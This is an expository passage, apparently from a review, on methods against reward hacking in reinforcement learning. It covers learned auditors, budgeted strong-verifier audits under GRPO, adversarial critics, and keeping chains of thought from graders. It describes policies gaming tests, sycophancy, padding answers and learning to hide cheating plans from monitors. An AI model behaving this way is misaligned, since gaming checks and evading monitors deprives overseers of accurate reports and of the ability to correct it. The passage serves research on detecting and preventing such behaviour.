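To train the auditor, Beigi and colleagues need examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are answers that people preferred in the original preference data. The bad ones come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good. They therefore rank its answers by a suspicion score:

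$$S = (1-C)\,G$$

$G$ is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, divided by how far the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. $C$ compares the direction in activation space from the rejected answer to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, and is 1 if they point the same way. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so $G = 2$. If $C$ is 0.9, the Hacker's answer looks like a better version of what people liked, and $S$ is only 0.2, compared with 1.4 if $C$ is 0.3.

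This method can miss the labelers' own biases. If they tended to prefer longer answers, length is part of the preferred direction, and a padded answer will have a high $C$. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In practice, $C$ contributed fairly little. An auditor trained with $G$ alone had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the full score.

Once the auditor is trained, they freeze it and train a new policy with the reward

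$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. Take two answers that both score 0.9. In one test, the auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With those values and $\gamma = 2$, the genuine answer keeps a reward of 0.71 and the exploit keeps 0.04.

### What the formula does to a negative score

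Multiplying by a number below 1 lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. Suppose a mediocre but honest answer scores −1 with an auditor confidence of 0.9, and a flagged answer scores −2 with a confidence of 0.2. With $\gamma = 2$, the rewards become −0.81 and −0.08, so the flagged answer goes from one point behind to 0.73 ahead.

Beigi and colleagues don't say how they handle negative scores. They report scores of around 0.9 for high-scoring answers, so they may have rescaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which would avoid the problem. Anyone applying the formula to an ordinary reward model would need to do something similar, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine where zero lies, and about half of the model's scores could easily be negative. Even when all scores are positive, adding 5 to each changes how much a flagged answer loses. Subtracting a penalty that grows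 with the auditor's doubt would avoid both problems.

### How much of the gain comes from the auditor?

The experiments covered three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming, in which the policy manipulates or hard-codes its way past visible tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Starting model | PPO, original reward | PPO, retrained reward model | PPO, gated reward |
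|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs passing held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The retrained reward model is the most informative comparison. Beigi and colleagues added the Hacker's answers to the reward model's preference data and then trained a policy with no auditor. This alone achieved almost four fifths of the reduction in sycophancy and nearly two thirds of the reduction in code gaming. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the Hacker's answers, even without an auditor. The auditor's clearest advantage was in helpfulness, which fell by almost 9 points with the retrained reward model and by less than 1 with the gated reward.

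Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the auditor checking every answer throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model. But the auditor is also frozen by then, so a policy could learn to evade it too. They expect the auditor to remain effective because the Hacker attacked it harder than an ordinary policy would. That is plausible for runs of this length, but they don't report a longer run that would test it.

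Some of these outcomes depend on AI graders. GPT-4 classified which programs counted as gaming, and GPT-4o compared the policies' answers with the starting model's. In the test above, GPT-4 gave genuine answers an average score of 0.78 and exploits 0.34, a narrower gap than the auditor's, so the gaming rates may be somewhat off. The lengths and the held-out tests don't depend on AI graders. The gated policy beat ordinary PPO by 1.3 points on the held-out tests, but the results table doesn't show how much the three runs varied.

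A few of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It says true performance on code collapses below the starting model's under ordinary PPO, but in the results table PPO scores 5.5 points above the starting model. In one test the auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of each group. Error rates that low would require a higher AUC than the 0.79 to 0.84 reported elsewhere, though the two tests may have used different answers.

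An auditor also works best on the kind of hacking it was trained on. One trained on sycophancy detected excessive length almost as well as an auditor trained on length, but did little better than chance on code, with an AUC of 0.58. Using that auditor during training lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while using one trained on code lowered it to 19.6%. Training a Hacker only to game code also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

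### Spending a limited number of reliable checks

Sometimes a developer has a check that is more reliable than the reward, such as a full test suite, but lacks the resources to run it on every answer. In their preprint *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this check a strong verifier. They study which answers to run it on and what reward to give an answer that fails.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B writes 16 programs for each coding problem. A weak check gives 3.5 points to a program that passes and 0.5 to one that runs but fails. The model can tamper with the weak check, so some passing programs are hacks that would fail the real tests. The strong verifier only has to examine programs that passed the weak check.

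Which of them to examine depends on how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. If $k$ of the $K$ answers in a group pass and the rest all get the same failure reward, the advantage of a passing answer is

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation (here computed with $K-1$ in the denominator), so the reward values cancel out. With 16 answers, each passing answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, 1.68 if four pass, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. An undetected hack is therefore reinforced most strongly when it is the only answer that passed. Eight hacks in one group have a larger total advantage, 7.75, but catching them all takes eight checks.

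Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups in order of how many answers passed, starting with the fewest, until the budget runs out. They prove that, among rules that choose whole groups by pass count and give every caught hack the same reward, this one leaves the least total advantage on hacks. The proof requires that a check be worth no more in groups with many passes than in groups with few, which could fail if most answers that were the only pass in their group were correct. In the first five steps of training, 55% to 63% of the answers checked by this rule were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were audited in random order.

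### Why a caught hack should score below a failure

If an audit gives a caught hack the same 0.5 reward as any other failure, the policy may learn nothing from that group. Suppose a group contains four hacks and twelve honest failures. Before the audit, each hack has an advantage of 1.68 and each failure −0.56. Lowering the four hacks to 0.5 gives all sixteen answers the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Meanwhile, hacks in unaudited groups are still reinforced at full strength.

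Li and colleagues instead reflect the reward around the failure reward. With $a$ for passing and $b$ for failing, a caught hack gets

$$c = 2b - a$$

which is $2 \times 0.5 - 3.5 = -2.5$. The group's average is now −0.25, each hack has an advantage of −1.68 and each failure 0.56. The update pushes against hacking exactly as hard as it would have pushed for it.

Any partial discount would leave the hacks ahead. If they got 1.0 instead of 3.5, they would still beat the failures, and dividing by the standard deviation would restore their full advantage of 1.68. The gating formula of Beigi and colleagues could have this problem if a developer used it with GRPO, since it shrinks a flagged reward towards zero and never pushes it below. (They used PPO, which doesn't normalize rewards within a group in this way.)

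All training runs lasted 40 steps and began from a policy that was already hacking in 24.2% of its answers. The table shows the share of hacks in the last ten steps. A range covers three runs, and the two rows with eight groups each show a single run.

| Answers audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A third of passing answers, chosen one by one at random | −2.5 | 45.6% to 55.8% |
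| A third of passing answers, groups in random order | −2.5 | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| A third of passing answers, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | Near zero |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| Every passing answer | 0.5 | 1.4% to 21.1% |
| Every passing answer | −2.5 | None |

Random audits failed even with the full penalty, and a full audit without that penalty could leave some hacking behind. The rule that starts with the fewest passes also used only about half as many checks as the random audits, because its budget is a fraction of the passing answers and fewer answers passed once the hacks disappeared.

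Removing the hacks didn't make the policy detectably better at solving held-out LeetCode problems. It did help in a second environment, Countdown-Code, where Qwen2.5-3B has to reach a target number by arithmetic. In one run there, 50% of the answers were still hacks under random group audits, and the policy's solve rate on held-out problems was 5.3 percentage points lower than with the fewest-passes rule.

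### Partial audits compared with a full audit

In Countdown-Code, the partial audit gave nearly the same result as checking every passing answer with the same kind of penalty, and it used 28% as many checks. Its held-out accuracy was 2.1 points lower in one run, equal in another, and 2.2 points higher in the third.

A statistician might prefer a random audit with a larger penalty to make up for the hacks it misses. In Countdown-Code a passing answer earns 1.2 and the reflected penalty is −0.8. If the developer checks 28% of passing answers, each caught hack would need a reward of

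$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} \approx -5.94$$

so that hacks earn −0.8 on average, counting both the ones that get caught and the ones that don't. This did suppress hacking, once Li and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which limits how much a huge penalty can do. But held-out accuracy ended 6.1 to 11.8 points below that of the fewest-passes rule. Another correction that matches the full audit on average, applied to whole groups, ended 8.0 to 11.5 points below. Since the full audit itself did well, the loss must come from the randomness of these estimates and from which groups got checked. Li and colleagues haven't worked out which part of the randomness does the damage.

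An audit can also fail because it covers too few answers. When a tenth of the passing answers were audited, 40% to 45% of the LeetCode answers were hacks at the end of training. Auditing a fifth brought this below 0.3%. A much heavier penalty of −11.5 worked at first with a tenth audited, but hacking returned within the same run and reached 44.9% when the run was extended.

A developer can partly predict before training whether hacking will persist despite the audit. Li and colleagues labeled the answers to about 1,000 prompts at the starting point and calculated whether the total advantage on hacks would be positive or negative after the audit. The sign correctly predicted whether hacking would persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered the prediction in advance. They didn't compare the sign with a simpler predictor, and the size of the total poorly predicted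 which audit would work best.

### If the strong verifier were an AI

The strong verifier in these experiments is a real test suite for LeetCode and a program that checks the arithmetic for Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues assume that the verifier is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. They warn that training would push the policy towards any blind spots in the verifier. An AI auditor may well violate both assumptions, as the judge-hacking experiments showed.

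Under the same formula, a lone hack in a group of 16 would get an advantage of −3.75 when caught and 3.75 when missed. If an AI auditor caught 70% of hacks, the average would be −1.5, so training would still discourage the hack. If it caught only 40%, the average would be 0.75, and training would reinforce the hack. By the end of Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge caught about 9% of wrong answers. At that rate, a lone hack would keep, on average, about four fifths of the advantage it gets when missed.

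False alarms would also do the most damage in low-pass groups. A lone passing answer there may be the policy's only correct solution, and a false alarm would turn its advantage from 3.75 to −3.75. A developer who wants to use an AI as the strong verifier therefore needs to measure both error rates on answers from these groups, where the problems are hard and the auditor is probably least accurate. Making the auditor commit to its own solution first might help, but only on problems it can solve.

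Another approach uses the auditor's flags without penalizing the flagged answers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that such penalties can teach a policy to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, lets the policy learn from flagged answers but confines those updates to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could also remove hacks the monitor had never detected. They tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

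### A critic whose objections need confirmation

CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, and the critic in Google DeepMind's debate experiment could win by wearing the judge down with long critiques. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the reward for such objections. Its critic names one specific fault it predicts in an answer, and an external validator checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

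The design suits tasks with too many requirements to check one by one. A biography is fully correct only if every claim in it is true, and a program only if it handles every possible input. If $R(x,y,c)$ is 1 when answer $y$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 when it doesn't, the answer is correct only when the lowest of these values is 1. Wu and colleagues train the critic $\pi_c$ to look for that lowest value while the policy $\pi$ tries to raise it:

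$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi_c} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big], \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \quad c \sim \pi_c(\cdot \mid x,y)$$

If a critic always picked a false claim when an answer contained one, checking only the claim it picked would work as well as checking every claim. But critics sometimes pick a true claim from an answer that also contains false ones, and the policy then gets full credit for the answer.

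This method was tested on short biographies. The critic picked a suspicious claim, and a tool called FactScore checked it against Wikipedia. The results below are for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences about each of 50 people who weren't in the training data.

| Training method | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
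| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactScore on every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth as many checks as the method that verified every claim, and its answers were about as accurate. But FactScore provided both the training signal and the final scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit one of its weaknesses would score well in this table. This favors RLAC and the exhaustive method over the reward model. It affects the comparison between RLAC and the exhaustive method less, since both trained on FactScore's verdicts.

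The validator's confirmation was essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, training slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy, from 61.9% to 60.7%. With a critic that didn't train alongside the policy, 82.5% of claims were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with the trained critic. But the policy achieved this partly by making fewer claims. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

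The validator also keeps the critic's false alarms from harming the policy. In a similar experiment on code, the critic proposed test cases that it predicted a program would fail, but only about 40% of them exposed a real error. Without validation, an audit would have penalized many programs for faults they didn't have. When the critic was not updated, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in a few rounds, as the policy learned to pass the kinds of tests the critic usually proposed.

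The gains on code were small. Training Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with RLAC raised its average over several coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for a method that ran all the available tests. For the instruction-tuned version, the averages were 55.1 before training, 56.6 with RLAC and 55.9 with all the tests. RLAC used only 2,000 training problems, about 9% as many as the other method, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. Running a unit test takes very little compute, so this saving matters less than the one on biographies.

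RLAC works only when someone can state the fault and a tool can check it. A tool can check a date of birth against an encyclopedia, but no comparable tool can confirm that an essay is shallow or that advice is unwise. For those objections, the validator would have to be another AI judge, which the policy could learn to exploit.

### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants this documentation to become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and says that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

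According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend cleaning up training data with AI agents and manual review, and tuning graders to penalize models that exploit their environment. They also recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it.

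Suppose a model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so. A grader that reads this can lower the reward, but the model can then raise its reward either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. If it learns to hide the plan, the grader will flag less cheating even though the cheating continues, and the developer will have lost a way to detect it.

Hiding the chain of thought from the grader makes it worse at catching reward hacks, possibly much worse. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, had GPT-4o look for reward hacking by a more advanced reasoning model on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. But hiding the reasoning keeps that reasoning useful to a separate monitor, which can still alert people or pause a run as long as its verdicts stay out of the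 reward.

Developers have found this separation hard to maintain. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear decline in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It also expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause a decline. In an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long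 time.

In its November 18 update, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was measuring during training how reliably monitors can detect bad behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.
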